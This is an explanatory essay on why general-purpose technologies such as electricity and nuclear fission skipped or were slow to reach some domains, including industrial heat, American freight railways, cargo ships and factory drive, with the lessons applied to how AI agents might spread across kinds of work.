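# Why general-purpose technologies skip some domains, and what that suggests for the deployment of AI agents

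## General-purpose technologies and the uses they never reached

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Economists have mainly studied how far such technologies spread and how much growth follows, and have paid less attention to where they did not reach.

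Electricity lights buildings, turns most factory machinery and runs every computer, but American factories usually burn fuel to dry, melt or boil things. Process heating takes more than half of the energy that US manufacturers use, and *Alternative Thermal Technologies for Industrial Process Heat* (Nevills, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of that heat coming from natural gas, coal and byproduct fuels at over 95%. Electric furnaces, induction heaters and industrial heat pumps can reach the temperatures needed for much of this heat. Yet more than a century after electricity became available, it supplies only a small share of one of the largest energy uses in the economy.

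Such gaps now matter in practice because of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software or machines to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Many people expect agents to enter most kinds of work. Promoters of electricity, nuclear fission and computing had similar hopes, but each time some domains (fields of use with their own users, rules and existing methods) adopted the technology late or never. Whether agents will repeat this pattern depends on its causes.

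### The three tests

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out three tests in 1995. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that a wide range of industries can use it. It must get better and cheaper over the years. It must also make its users' own inventing more productive, which they called innovational complementarity. For example, when each machine in a factory got its own electric motor, owners could lay out the floor in the order of the work. Such inventions raise demand for better versions of the original technology, whose makers then improve it again.

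None of these tests requires a technology to spread everywhere. The 1995 wording requires only "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors", and the first test in Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) is that the technology should spread to "most sectors". Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity with information technology, perhaps the two most important cases, and found that Americans had adopted electricity more broadly.

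The third test makes uneven adoption likely. If much of the benefit comes from inventions that users must make themselves, which economists call co-invention, then sectors where this is hard will adopt later. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, formally model sectors that differ and adopt one after another, and use the model to characterise the early and late adopters of the transistor.

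A general-purpose technology is liable to skip domains where it has a strong competitor, even if it is irreplaceable in most of its uses. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use a stricter definition with six characteristics, one of which is having no close substitutes, and this seems at first to rule out skipping. They use the requirement to exclude things like the felt-tip pen, which the economic historian Alexander Field had offered as a "general-purpose" innovation of no great consequence. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject it, arguing that almost every technology on anyone's list has substitutes. Even electricity competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s. Both positions are partly right because whether a technology has substitutes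 depends on the domain. Nothing can replace electricity in a computer, but plenty of things can replace it in a cooker or a boiler.

### Four outcomes

A technology's absence from a domain can mean several things. Some uses were never feasible. Nineteenth-century promoters proposed carrying passengers from London to Edinburgh in minutes through a tube in near-vacuum, and nobody has yet built such a line. A skipped domain is one where the technology could do the job and people seriously proposed it, yet it did little or none of the work for decades, as with electric process heat. In a delayed domain, the technology arrived much later than its promoters expected. Factory owners, for example, were slow to replace steam-driven shafts with electric motors. Other uses were adopted and later abandoned. Airships carried cargo and paying passengers in the early twentieth century, until the Hindenburg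 fire killed 35 of the 97 people aboard and aeroplanes took over the traffic.

The airship and vacuum-tube cases come from *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil's 2023 book on failed inventions. Smil sorts whole inventions into those that turned out harmful, those that disappointed, and those still awaited. He puts nuclear fission among the disappointments, with supersonic flight. Sorting by domain is more useful here, because one technology can fare differently in each. Fission still powers submarines, never took over merchant shipping, and generated electricity in Germany until the government closed the power stations.

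We can tell only in hindsight whether a technology has skipped a use or is just slow to reach it. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have counted electric motors in factories among the skipped uses. Anyone judging AI agents after a few years of deployment is in the same position, and should be slow to conclude that agents will never be used in a domain because they aren't used there yet.

### Did nuclear fission ever qualify?

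Promoters of nuclear fission treated it as a general-purpose technology almost from the start. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 committed the United States to civilian nuclear power, and in the same period engineers worked on reactors for aircraft and merchant ships and on nuclear explosives for digging harbours. Fission's lasting uses were narrower, in power stations, warships and the production of medical isotopes.

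Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, nonetheless counts nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies, with aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He aims to show how much all six owed to military spending, and he asserts the "pervasive impact" of the group without testing each one. His account of nuclear power covers only the bomb, a submarine reactor and the power stations that descended from it, which are few uses for a technology he calls pervasive. Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, found the research behind Ruttan's book too casual to support its conclusions.

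Bekar and colleagues count a technology with a single broad use, such as railways, as general-purpose if most of the economy uses it. Fission doesn't meet that test by supplying the grid, because most of the economy uses electricity, which can be generated in other ways. Bekar and colleagues also suggest a thought experiment in which we remove a technology, let everyone switch to the next best alternative, and see how many later technologies disappear. Without electricity there would be no computers, radios or electron microscopes. Without fission, power companies would burn more coal and gas, which would cost more and pollute the air, but household appliances would still work. The serious losses would be submarines that can stay under water for months and some medical isotopes.

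Nuclear power's record of improvement is mixed. Ruttan reports that in 1962 seven prototype commercial plants were running with different coolants and moderators (the materials that slow neutrons so that the reaction continues). By the middle of the decade the experimenting was over and two American designs had become the standard. What happened to construction costs afterwards is disputed.

Fission does worst on the third test. Ruttan remarks that utilities saw a reactor as "just another way to boil water", and if they were right, their customers had nothing to co-invent. A technology can still qualify if it fits easily into the existing economy. Lasers fitted in without much upheaval, and Bekar and colleagues count them because they made possible many uses, from astronomy to shop checkouts, that could not have existed otherwise. It is hard to list similar uses for fission outside the navy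 and hospitals.

Whether fission counts as a general-purpose technology depends partly on how the first test is worded. If potential is enough, fission had a decent claim in 1955. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, restates the test as "widely used", which fission does not meet. Fission is probably best described as a candidate that never became a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues say much the same of hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread.

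Fission belongs in the comparison even though it never reached most sectors. Counting only technologies that did would exclude the ones that skipped the most domains and make the spread of the rest look inevitable. AI agents are, for now, candidates for general-purpose status. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argued that calling AI a general-purpose technology was premature, and noted that researchers had already applied the label freely, including to carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. AI has spread a great deal since then, but we can still only forecast how many domains agents will enter.

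### The selection problem

The historical record has the same bias. The historian Edgerton complains in *Creole technologies and global histories* that most accounts of technology follow the early years of technologies that later became important, and so describe neither what people were using at the time nor what they were inventing. His best example is the horse, which a railway history centred on the locomotive could easily leave out. In 1924 the largest British railway company owned 10,000 locomotives, 10,000 horses and just over a thousand motor vehicles. Trains moved goods between towns, but horses took them from the station to the shop, so more trains meant more horses.

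Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, similarly complains that historians have neglected failures in favour of what worked. Failures are also difficult to study because calling a technology a failure is a judgement. Gooday, in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, points out that some historians treat failed technologies as a separate, pathological class, while others see failure as an ordinary step towards success, and that they have not always stated their assumptions. Skipped domains are somewhat safer to count than failed technologies, because identifying one requires only a job, a proposal to use the technology for it, and a record of who ended up doing the work.

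The list of skipped domains therefore has to come from what contemporaries proposed in company prospectuses, government programmes, trade journals and patents. One can then trace what became of each proposal, including the embarrassing ones. Because proposals are easy to make, it makes sense to count only those on which somebody spent substantial money or for which somebody sought permission.

Even a careful list of this kind will miss some uses. The designers and sponsors of ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew, did not foresee that people would use it mainly for personal and commercial e-mail. Bresnahan gives a reason to expect such surprises. Inventors know what is technically feasible, scattered users know what would be valuable to them, and the overlap often becomes visible only after an early product is on the market. Old proposals are therefore a good guide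 to the expected uses that never arrived, but not to everything a technology will do.

The closest thing to an existing catalogue is *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. It has three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and a longer list of plausible ones, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the cases came from brainstorming, asking around and searching written work. The project looks for cases in which worry about harm to others overrode an incentive to go ahead, so a technology that was simply too expensive does not qualify. Such a catalogue can show that restraint happens, but not how often restraint rather than cost was the reason.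 AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also says it is unclear who could have captured the value at stake, and whether the temptation was closer to ten billion dollars or a trillion. If nobody could have collected the money, lack of profit explains the restraint about as well as concern about harm does.

### The adoption condition

To compare cases this different it helps to have one rule. A use spreads when the gain on each unit of work, less the expected loss from failures, exceeds the fixed cost of adaptation spread over the units produced, and when nobody able to block the use does so. The first part can be written as

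g − pD > F/q

where g is the gain per unit over the rival method (the best other way of doing the same job at the time), net of running costs; p is the chance that a unit fails; D is the damage that one failure does; F is the yearly fixed cost of adaptation, including rebuilding, retraining and co-invention; and q is the number of units a year. The rule is this reference's own shorthand for sorting cases, and no theorem stands behind it.

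A hypothetical inspection method saves a factory $2 on each part but fails once in 10,000 parts, causing $5,000 of damage each time. The expected loss is 50 cents a part, which leaves a gain of $1.50. If adapting the production line costs $300,000 a year, the method is worth adopting only above 200,000 parts a year, and a smaller factory is better off keeping its old method. If each failure did $20,000 of damage instead, the expected loss would be $2 a part, which would cancel the saving at any volume. Higher volume spreads the cost of adaptation over more parts but does not reduce the expected loss on each one, so work in which a single error can kill is a different problem from work that is only expensive to reorganise.

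Some evidence supports keeping g and F apart. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economists have concentrated on the costs of co-invention and neglected the particular benefit each technology offers, which is worth more to some users than to others. They revisit a study of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000. Establishments in large cities were more likely to adopt advanced internet systems, such as software for running a whole firm's operations, which need expertise that is easier to find in a city. Establishments in smaller places were more likely to adopt e-mail and web browsing, which needed little expertise and offered cheap communication, worth most to firms that were far from everyone else.

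The rule treats its quantities as fixed, but they change over time. Rival methods improve, which shrinks g. F tends to fall as suppliers and early adopters solve the common problems, and nobody knows p for a new technology until some people have taken the risk of using it. A firm deciding whether to adopt includes in D only the damage that it will have to pay for. Harm to bystanders enters the decision through liability law or through people who can block the use, and those people weigh the outcomes differently. Regulators, as AI Impacts observes, take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so a large g may hardly influence them.

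In some domains the existing method stayed cheaper, so g was too small. In others the technology lacked complements, meaning other things that must exist before it is worth using, such as a power grid or trained staff, so F was too large for the q that users could offer. Danger raises pD. Regulation and public refusal can stop a use even when the inequality holds.

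## First explanation: the existing method stayed cheaper

The simplest explanation for why a technology skips a domain is that buyers compared prices and chose a cheaper method. This can happen even when the technology is able to do the job and no disaster or ban has kept it out. It is a fairly good explanation for why American factories burn fuel for heat, American freight railways run on diesel, and cargo ships never adopted nuclear reactors.

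### Why factories kept the flame

Nevills and colleagues, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calculated what it costs an American factory to deliver a megawatt-hour of heat to the material being heated. They added the yearly costs of equipment, maintenance and energy, and divided the total by the heat delivered. At average 2024 prices, electricity cost $80.80 a megawatt-hour and natural gas $15.66. An electric resistance heater, which works like the wire in a toaster, delivered heat for $83 a megawatt-hour. A typical gas burner delivered it for $48, and a well-optimised one for $32.

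Equipment costs explain almost none of the gap. By their estimate, the electric heater costs $50,000 per megawatt and the burner $224,000, and buying and maintaining the heater accounts for less than a dollar of the $83. Even if the fixed cost F in the adoption condition were zero, the factory would lose money by switching, because the gain per unit, g, is negative, and a bigger factory would lose more.

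The same is true of boilers, which make steam and hot water. According to the International Energy Agency's *Can low-temperature heat in factories be electrified competitively?*, an electric boiler costs about as much to buy and install as a gas one, but about four times as much to run in the United States and twice as much in China. The American figure follows almost directly from the prices above. Electricity costs about five times as much as gas for the same energy, but a gas boiler wastes about a fifth of the energy in its fuel, so the ratio falls to roughly four.

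Yet electricity at these prices has become the main way to drive machines. Control Design, a trade magazine, reported in 2013 that electricity powered about 89% of the motors in American manufacturing. In one regional breakdown of a 2022 survey by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, factories used nearly fifteen times as much electricity as gas to drive machines, but over ten times as much gas as electricity for process heating, so the same plant presumably often buys both.

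Electric motors let factories move a wasteful step, turning heat into motion, to a large power station. That step always wastes much of the heat. A factory with its own steam engine lost that heat in a small engine on site, and lost more power in the belts and shafts that drove each machine. The power station wastes less heat, and electric motors eventually eliminated the belts. The factory paid more for each unit of energy but needed far fewer units. A furnace has no such step to move because it uses heat directly. If a power station burns gas to supply an electric furnace, the station turns heat into motion and then into electricity, and the furnace turns the electricity back into heat. Nevills and colleagues estimate that the American grid consumes about three units of fuel for each unit of electricity it delivers.

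Flames were already roughly efficient in boilers, but they do much worse in furnaces. In the Oak Ridge comparison, the typical furnace burner gets 35% of its energy into the material, an optimised one 55%, and a neglected old one about 15%. But a resistance heater gets about 33% of the power station's fuel energy into the material, slightly less than the typical burner. Even a fairly wasteful flame could therefore stay in use, because electric heat saved no fuel and its price also had to cover power stations and wires. At the Oak Ridge prices, a resistance heater is cheaper than a gas burner only if the burner is less than about 20% efficient, and the owner of a burner that bad would do better to buy a new burner.

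The price gap is even wider for much industrial heat. Natural gas supplies about 55% of American industrial heat and coal about 5%, but another 36% comes from byproduct fuels, such as oil refinery waste gases. A plant that makes its own fuel this way would have to give up a nearly free supply and buy electricity instead.

Manufacturers did adopt electric heat for jobs where it could do something a flame could not. Induction heating uses a magnetic field to generate heat inside a piece of metal, and costs about $149 a megawatt-hour in the Oak Ridge comparison, three times as much as a typical burner. Manufacturers still use it to temper gear teeth because they can control how deep the heat goes by changing the frequency, so g here includes the value of a better gear.

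Heat pumps are harder to explain by cost. A heat pump moves heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does, and so can deliver two to six units of heat for each unit of electricity. Nevills and colleagues put the cheapest kind at about $28 a megawatt-hour, below even the optimised burner, so factories should be buying them in large numbers. But that figure assumes the machine runs every hour of the year, which spreads its price of $580,000 per megawatt as thinly as possible, and this kind needs a large supply of waste heat. Boilers also do most of the low-temperature work that suits heat pumps best, and they waste much less heat than furnace burners. A gas boiler with 80% efficiency and the same equipment cost as the burner would deliver heat for roughly $23 a megawatt-hour. The IEA finds that in the United States, buying and installing a heat pump costs almost as much per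 unit of heat as the full cost of a gas boiler, including fuel. Kubiak, Chhabra and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Flipping the Switch*, modelled paper mills, breweries, dairies and other plants in California and found that, at the electricity rates of the time, heat from a pump drawing on outdoor air cost more than heat from gas in every industry.

Manufacturers mostly blame money for keeping them from electric heating. Nevills and colleagues asked 17 representatives of large manufacturing firms what prevented them from adopting it, allowing more than one answer. Fourteen chose a lack of financial incentives, ten chose technological limits and five chose a lack of awareness. Nobody chose regulation. The sample is small, and the researchers suspect that some respondents underrated the technology, but the answers offer little evidence that danger or public refusal was the obstacle.

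### Why American freight trains still run on diesel

Electric railways have the opposite problem. An electric locomotive has no diesel engine to maintain and usually runs on cheaper energy than a diesel, so g is positive on every ton it moves. But F is large, because the railway must hang wire over the whole route, build substations, raise bridges and rework the signals, and all of this costs about the same whether two trains a day pass or fifty.

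American railways mostly chose not to electrify. According to Lu and Allen's *Intermittent Electrification with Battery Locomotives and the Post-Diesel Future* (2023), electrification peaked at around 1% of total US railway mileage, in places such as mountain crossings, tunnels and the corridor between New York and Washington. The last electric freight trains on the main network ran in 1981.

The US Department of Transportation (DOT 1972) estimated that electric trains became a better choice than diesel once about 39 million tons of train, including the cars, passed over each mile of track a year. With modern equipment, that is about six trains a day of 125 fully loaded cars each. DOT judged that electrification was probably practical for 10% of American main-line track, which carried half of the nation's traffic.

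The adoption condition shows why the threshold is so sharp. Suppose the wires and everything that goes with them cost $50,000 a mile each year, roughly a tenth of what a 1983 federal study expected a mile to cost to build. If a railway breaks even at 39 million tons a year, the gain must be $50,000 divided by 39 million, or about an eighth of a cent per gross ton-mile. On a line that carries 10 million tons, the fixed cost is half a cent per ton-mile, four times the gain, and the railway loses about $37,000 a mile every year. With the same locomotives and wires, it makes about $53,000 a mile on a line that carries 80 million tons.

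A railway in British Columbia electrified a branch line and later went back to diesel, both times because of cost. *Cost and Benefit Risk Framework for Modern Railway Electrification Options* (Dick, Walthall and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US railway regulator, describes how BC Rail rejected electrification of its main line in 1968 and of a proposed coal branch in 1975. By 1981 it was building the branch and had learned that diesel trains would need an $18.1 million ventilation system in two long tunnels. Electrifying the whole branch cost $20.9 million and made the ventilation unnecessary, so the railway did so, with some help from government energy funds. When the first mining contracts expired in the late 1990s, traffic fell from six trains a day to less than one. The company went back to diesel in 2000, though it had long since paid for the wires, because maintaining them and a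 few unusual locomotives cost more than they saved.

DOT's threshold accounts for the 90% of main line that never had enough traffic. It does not account for the busiest tenth, which American railways also left without wires. The diesel locomotive explains a good deal of that. Railway Supply's *Electrics in the diesel age*, an article by the railway writer William Middleton, gives the figures from a study that the New York Central railway made in 1946 for its line between Harmon and Buffalo:

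| Option | Capital cost | Yearly saving over modern steam |
|---|---|---|
| Modern steam | $80.5 million | none |
| Diesel | $104.5 million | just under $1.8 million |
| Electric | $135 million | just over $2.9 million |

Compared with steam, diesels gave about 60% of the savings of electrification for 44% of the extra capital. The additional money that electrification needed beyond the cost of diesels would have returned only 3.75%. Railways came out of the war with worn-out equipment and little cash, and they had better uses for that money. If steam had been the only alternative, electrification would have returned 5.39%, which is still modest but considerably more attractive. But diesels had just become available, so electrification had to compete with them instead.

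The studies of the 1970s and 1980s fit the cost explanation less well. After the oil shocks, several railways looked again at electrifying their busiest lines and estimated high returns. Conrail, the government-created successor to several bankrupt eastern railways, expected about 18%. Union Pacific's 1980 study of 959 miles of its main line found 31.8%. The federal study of 1983 found 19.4% for a network of 29,000 miles. None of these lines was electrified, though on a simple reading of the cost explanation all of them should have been.

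Dick and colleagues reviewed the old studies and the railways' internal papers, and blame the lack of electrification on high initial cost, uncertainty, and other investments that paid off sooner with less risk. A railway gains little from electrifying only part of a route, because its trains must then change locomotives on the way, so it would spend for years before saving anything. The savings depended on the gap between diesel and electricity prices over decades. In the 1983 study, the return was 19.4% if that gap widened and 14% if it stayed constant. Diesel prices began to fall before the study was finished. Union Pacific's engineers had also designed their wires too low for double-stacked container trains, which began running on the company's lines in 1982.

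The refusals were decisions about uncertain costs. A railway manager in 1980 had only a forecast of g. If it was wrong, the company could sell surplus diesel locomotives but could hardly sell several hundred miles of wire. It was therefore reasonable to demand a much higher return from the wire, and given what we know of later fuel prices, the managers who waited probably chose well.

### One reactor technology in three vehicles

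Nuclear submarines, merchant ships and aircraft make a useful comparison because they use the same fuel and differ only in the type of vehicle and the alternatives to it.

A reactor's main advantage is endurance. Nevills and colleagues note that one ton of uranium fuel can release more energy than 140,000 tons of coal, and a reactor needs no air. Both properties are worth a very high price in a submarine. Submarines of the Second World War ran on diesel engines that needed air, and under water they depended on batteries that lasted a day or two at low speed. When the American submarine Nautilus put to sea under nuclear power in 1955, it could stay submerged for as long as the crew could bear it. No other engine of the time could do that, so the navy had no cheaper alternative.

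On a cargo ship the same endurance is worth very little. The ship has all the air it needs, and it calls at ports that sell fuel. What remains of g is the saving on oil, which was cheap in the 1960s, and against it the owner must set a costly reactor, specially trained engineers, insurance, and permission to enter each port. Four countries built one ship each:

- The American Savannah, a government demonstration ship with cabins as well as cargo holds, entered service in 1962. A pay dispute between its officers and its reactor engineers helped to keep it idle for months, and the government retired it about a decade after it started.
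- The Otto Hahn, a West German ore carrier and research ship, ran on nuclear power from 1968 to 1979. It worked well technically. The owners then took out the reactor, put in diesel engines and kept the ship trading for many years.
- The Japanese Mutsu leaked radiation during its first reactor tests at sea in 1974, and local fishermen kept it out of its home port for weeks. It never carried commercial cargo.
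- The Soviet Sevmorput entered service in 1988 and has had the longest career, largely on Arctic routes, where fuel is hard to come by and endurance is worth more.

The Otto Hahn is the clearest evidence for the cost explanation, since the hull stayed the same and only the engine changed. The Mutsu fits this explanation least well, because danger and public opposition would have stopped the ship whatever it cost to run.

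Insurance shows why small scale is a disadvantage for a ship. American Nuclear Insurers charged an average premium of about $1 million a year for a site with one reactor in 2019, according to Nevills and colleagues. A 1,000-megawatt power station that runs 90% of the time spreads that over nearly 8 million megawatt-hours, at about 13 cents each. If a ship with a 15-megawatt plant, at full power 60% of the time, had to pay the same premium, it would pay almost $13 a megawatt-hour, a hundred times as much. An insurer might well charge a ship less, or more because it moves about and enters harbours. But the costs of safety staff and licensing also shrink much less than the reactor does, and these are all parts of F that a small vehicle has to spread over a small q.

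The US military began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946, hoping it could stay up for days. The main problem was weight. The crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, and a heavier aircraft needs a more powerful reactor, which needs more shielding. In the mid-1950s a modified B-36 bomber flew with a running reactor on board to test the shielding, but the reactor never drove the engines. Meanwhile, mid-air refuelling gave ordinary bombers intercontinental range, and ballistic missiles could reach the same targets without a crew. A crash would also have scattered radioactive material, so the expected loss pD was large, but the rival methods had removed most of the reason for building the aircraft by the time President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

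Interest in nuclear cargo ships has returned because shipping companies are under pressure to stop burning oil. In June 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, agreed to start revising its 1981 safety code for nuclear merchant ships. A rule or charge that made oil more expensive would raise g directly. The fixed costs remain, however. Nevills and colleagues estimate that a small modular reactor, a compact type that manufacturers hope to build in series, costs about $5.35 million per megawatt of heat, 24 times as much as a gas burner. They expect the price to fall only with large orders, which few buyers will place while the price is high. A shipowner also has to borrow that money before the first voyage, in a business where freight rates swing widely. Shipping may be a better prospect for reactors now than in 1962, but the case still depends on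 the price of the alternative.

### Is relative cost itself a product of policy?

An objection to this explanation is that costs depend partly on people's decisions. Governments set taxes, regulators approve tariffs, and lenders set interest rates. If those had been different, the existing method might not have been cheaper.

Railways are the best evidence for the objection, because other countries made the same comparison and chose to electrify. EU Reporter's *41% of EU railway lines have 2 or more tracks* (2026) gives the electrified share of lines in the European Union as 57.6% in 2024, up from 39.9% in 1990. The network shrank by 8.7% over the same period, and closures of unelectrified lines could explain about four of those 18 percentage points, but the rest came from new electrification. In 2022 the share reached 88% in Belgium and 75% in Sweden, according to Eurostat's *Characteristics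 of the railway network in Europe* (2024). It is 82% in China, 52% in Russia and 39% in the United Kingdom, according to figures India's railways minister gave to parliament, as reported by News On AIR (2025).

India has gone furthest and fastest in electrifying its railways. IANS's *India's railways reach 99.6 pc electrification, transports 741 crore passengers in 2025-26* (2026) reports that the country had 69,873 electrified route-kilometres in March 2026, up from 21,801 in 2014. The increase is slightly larger than the network that the 1983 American study proposed to electrify over 28 years. The railways saved 1.8 billion litres of diesel in 2024–25, much of which India would have had to import. The Indian government counts that saving as a benefit, but a private American railway earns nothing for reducing its country's oil imports.

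The interest rate matters about as much. DOT's 1972 review discounted future savings at 13% a year, over the thirty years to 2005. The yearly payment on a thirty-year loan at 13% is about 13.3% of the amount borrowed. At 4%, a rate at which many governments have been able to borrow, it is about 5.8%. If the whole fixed cost were capital, the break-even traffic would fall in the same proportion, from 39 million tons to about 17 million. This ignores maintenance, but it shows that a state and a private company can correctly reach opposite answers about the same line, with the same trains and fuel prices.

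On one modern American main line, diesel is cheaper for the railway, but electrification would be cheaper for society as a whole. Dick and colleagues modelled electrifying the 636 miles between Kansas City and Clovis, New Mexico, with 60 trains a day. It would cost about $2.05 billion, nearly half of it for signals and communications, largely because current returning through the rails interferes with the existing signal circuits. The railway would earn 7.2% a year on its investment over twenty years. The return rises to 23.5% when cleaner air and lower carbon emissions are also counted.

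Electricity tariffs raise a similar doubt about factories. Kubiak and colleagues, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigns for electrification, argue that American industrial customers pay more for power than it costs to produce and deliver one more unit. Many also pay a demand charge based on their highest fifteen minutes of use in the month, so a factory that adds a heat pump can pay for the extra power it uses and again through a higher demand charge. When Kubiak and colleagues priced electricity at the cost of the extra unit, the economics of heat pumps improved by 80 to 90% in California, and breweries and paperboard mills there could make heat more cheaply than with gas. In Michigan, where gas is much cheaper, the improvement was 40 to 50%, and heat pumps still cost more than gas. Part of the Californian result is due to the state's carbon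 scheme, which raises the price of gas.

The researchers point out that these figures are a lower limit on what a factory might pay. The tariff exceeds the cost of one extra unit of electricity partly because it also pays for the grid, and if heat pumps don't contribute, other customers will have to. Exempting heat pumps may well be the right policy, since the grid is there anyway, but some of the improvement comes from moving costs to other people's bills.

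Finland has cut its tax on industrial electricity and raised taxes on fossil fuels, and Germany is lowering network charges and taxes. The IEA also calculates that a German factory can make heat for 15% less than with gas alone if it keeps its gas boiler and uses an electric one about a fifth of the time, when power is cheap. Factories may therefore adopt electric heat for a few hours at a time, which a count of those that have switched completely would miss.

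The objection holds for railways. Where the state paid for the wires and counted the public benefits, electrification often went ahead, and the American result depended heavily on who owned the tracks and how much those owners paid for capital. The objection partly holds for low-temperature heat, where better tariffs would lead some industries to switch from gas but not others. It is much weaker for resistance heating in furnaces because, unless the power comes from a source that burns no fuel, any tariff has to cover the fuel that the power station wastes. Policy made even less difference for nuclear cargo ships. Governments paid for all four, so private interest rates and impatient shareholders cannot explain why no shipping company ordered another.

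## Second explanation: the complements were missing

Comparing prices can mislead when much of a technology's value depends on things nobody has built yet. In 1891 the owner of a large American factory would usually have found steam cheaper than electric motors. By 1929 electric motors provided 78% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Electricity had become cheaper, but owners had also built new kinds of factories, toolmakers had redesigned their machines, and utilities had extended their lines. According to the second explanation, a domain stays closed until complements like these exist. In the adoption condition, F stays high while each user has to build the complements alone, and g looks small because the best uses depend on them.

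### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change in American factories from what engineers and owners wrote at the time. In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there down to the machines. Other belts ran up through holes in the ceilings, which could let fire spread. The whole system turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and friction consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

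The first electric motors simply replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Large plants mostly didn't save money by this kind of switch, though small workshops did because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel.

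In the 1890s some factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could now stop one department without stopping the others, and the factories typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so this lowered total cost by less than 1%. That saving gave an owner with a working steam engine little reason to replace it.

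The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Without shafts overhead, there was room for travelling cranes and better lighting, and a plant could expand without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. If output rises by 25% with the same payroll and buildings, the payroll and building cost per unit falls by a fifth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts. These men were enthusiasts, and some speakers at their meetings sold electrical equipment, so the typical factory probably gained less.

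Unit drive needed things that a factory owner could not easily supply alone. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines to take a motor directly, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Cheap alternating-current motors ran at nearly fixed speeds, so they became more useful as machines became more specialised and needed fewer speeds. Factories also needed a supply of power. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it, after utilities had built large stations with steam turbines. Some utilities also helped with the engineering, since a factory that installed motors without planning the work around them might gain little. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering for free.

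The share of electric motors in factory drive rose from under 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909 and 53% in 1919. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. An owner who had paid for a sound mill designed around shafts would lose money by replacing it to get a better layout. The full benefit came mainly in new plants, and the 1920s were a good time to build them. Many were single-storey buildings with the machines in a line, so that materials moved straight through. Manufacturing output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it between 1919 and 1929, compared with less than 1% a year faster in the three decades or so before 1919.

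This surge in productivity is weaker evidence for the explanation than the slow spread of motors, because wages rose sharply at the same time. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave owners a reason to economise on labour with or without new motors. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and higher wages together. They also find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to most of manufacturing, but either electricity or higher wages could be that cause.

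David had already used the factory story in *Computer and Dynamo* to argue that people judging computers by their effect on productivity needed to allow more time. He also stressed that such transitions are path-dependent, meaning that early choices limit later ones. This only caused a delay in factories, because old buildings eventually wore out, but the early choice in the car industry lasted much longer.

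### Electric cars before the grid

In 1900 only about 20% of the cars produced in the United States ran on gasoline; the rest were electric or steam. Ten years later gasoline dominated. The usual explanation is that electric cars were expensive and technically inferior. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) tests this on a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models that American firms produced between 1895 and 1942. It combines each model's price and specifications with information about local markets, roads, gasoline supply and electricity generation, and estimates how these conditions affected a manufacturer's choice of technology.

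Electric cars cost more on average, but Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) reports that this was mostly because they were aimed at wealthy buyers. Prices were about equal once the researchers allowed for performance and other features. *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, the researchers' own summary in Scientific American, reports that electric cars of the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge. Their makers tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved roads also helped, since heavy batteries made the cars awkward on rough country roads. Gasoline was easier to introduce because a shopkeeper could sell it from a barrel. By the time the grid reached most households, the car industry had long since settled on gasoline.

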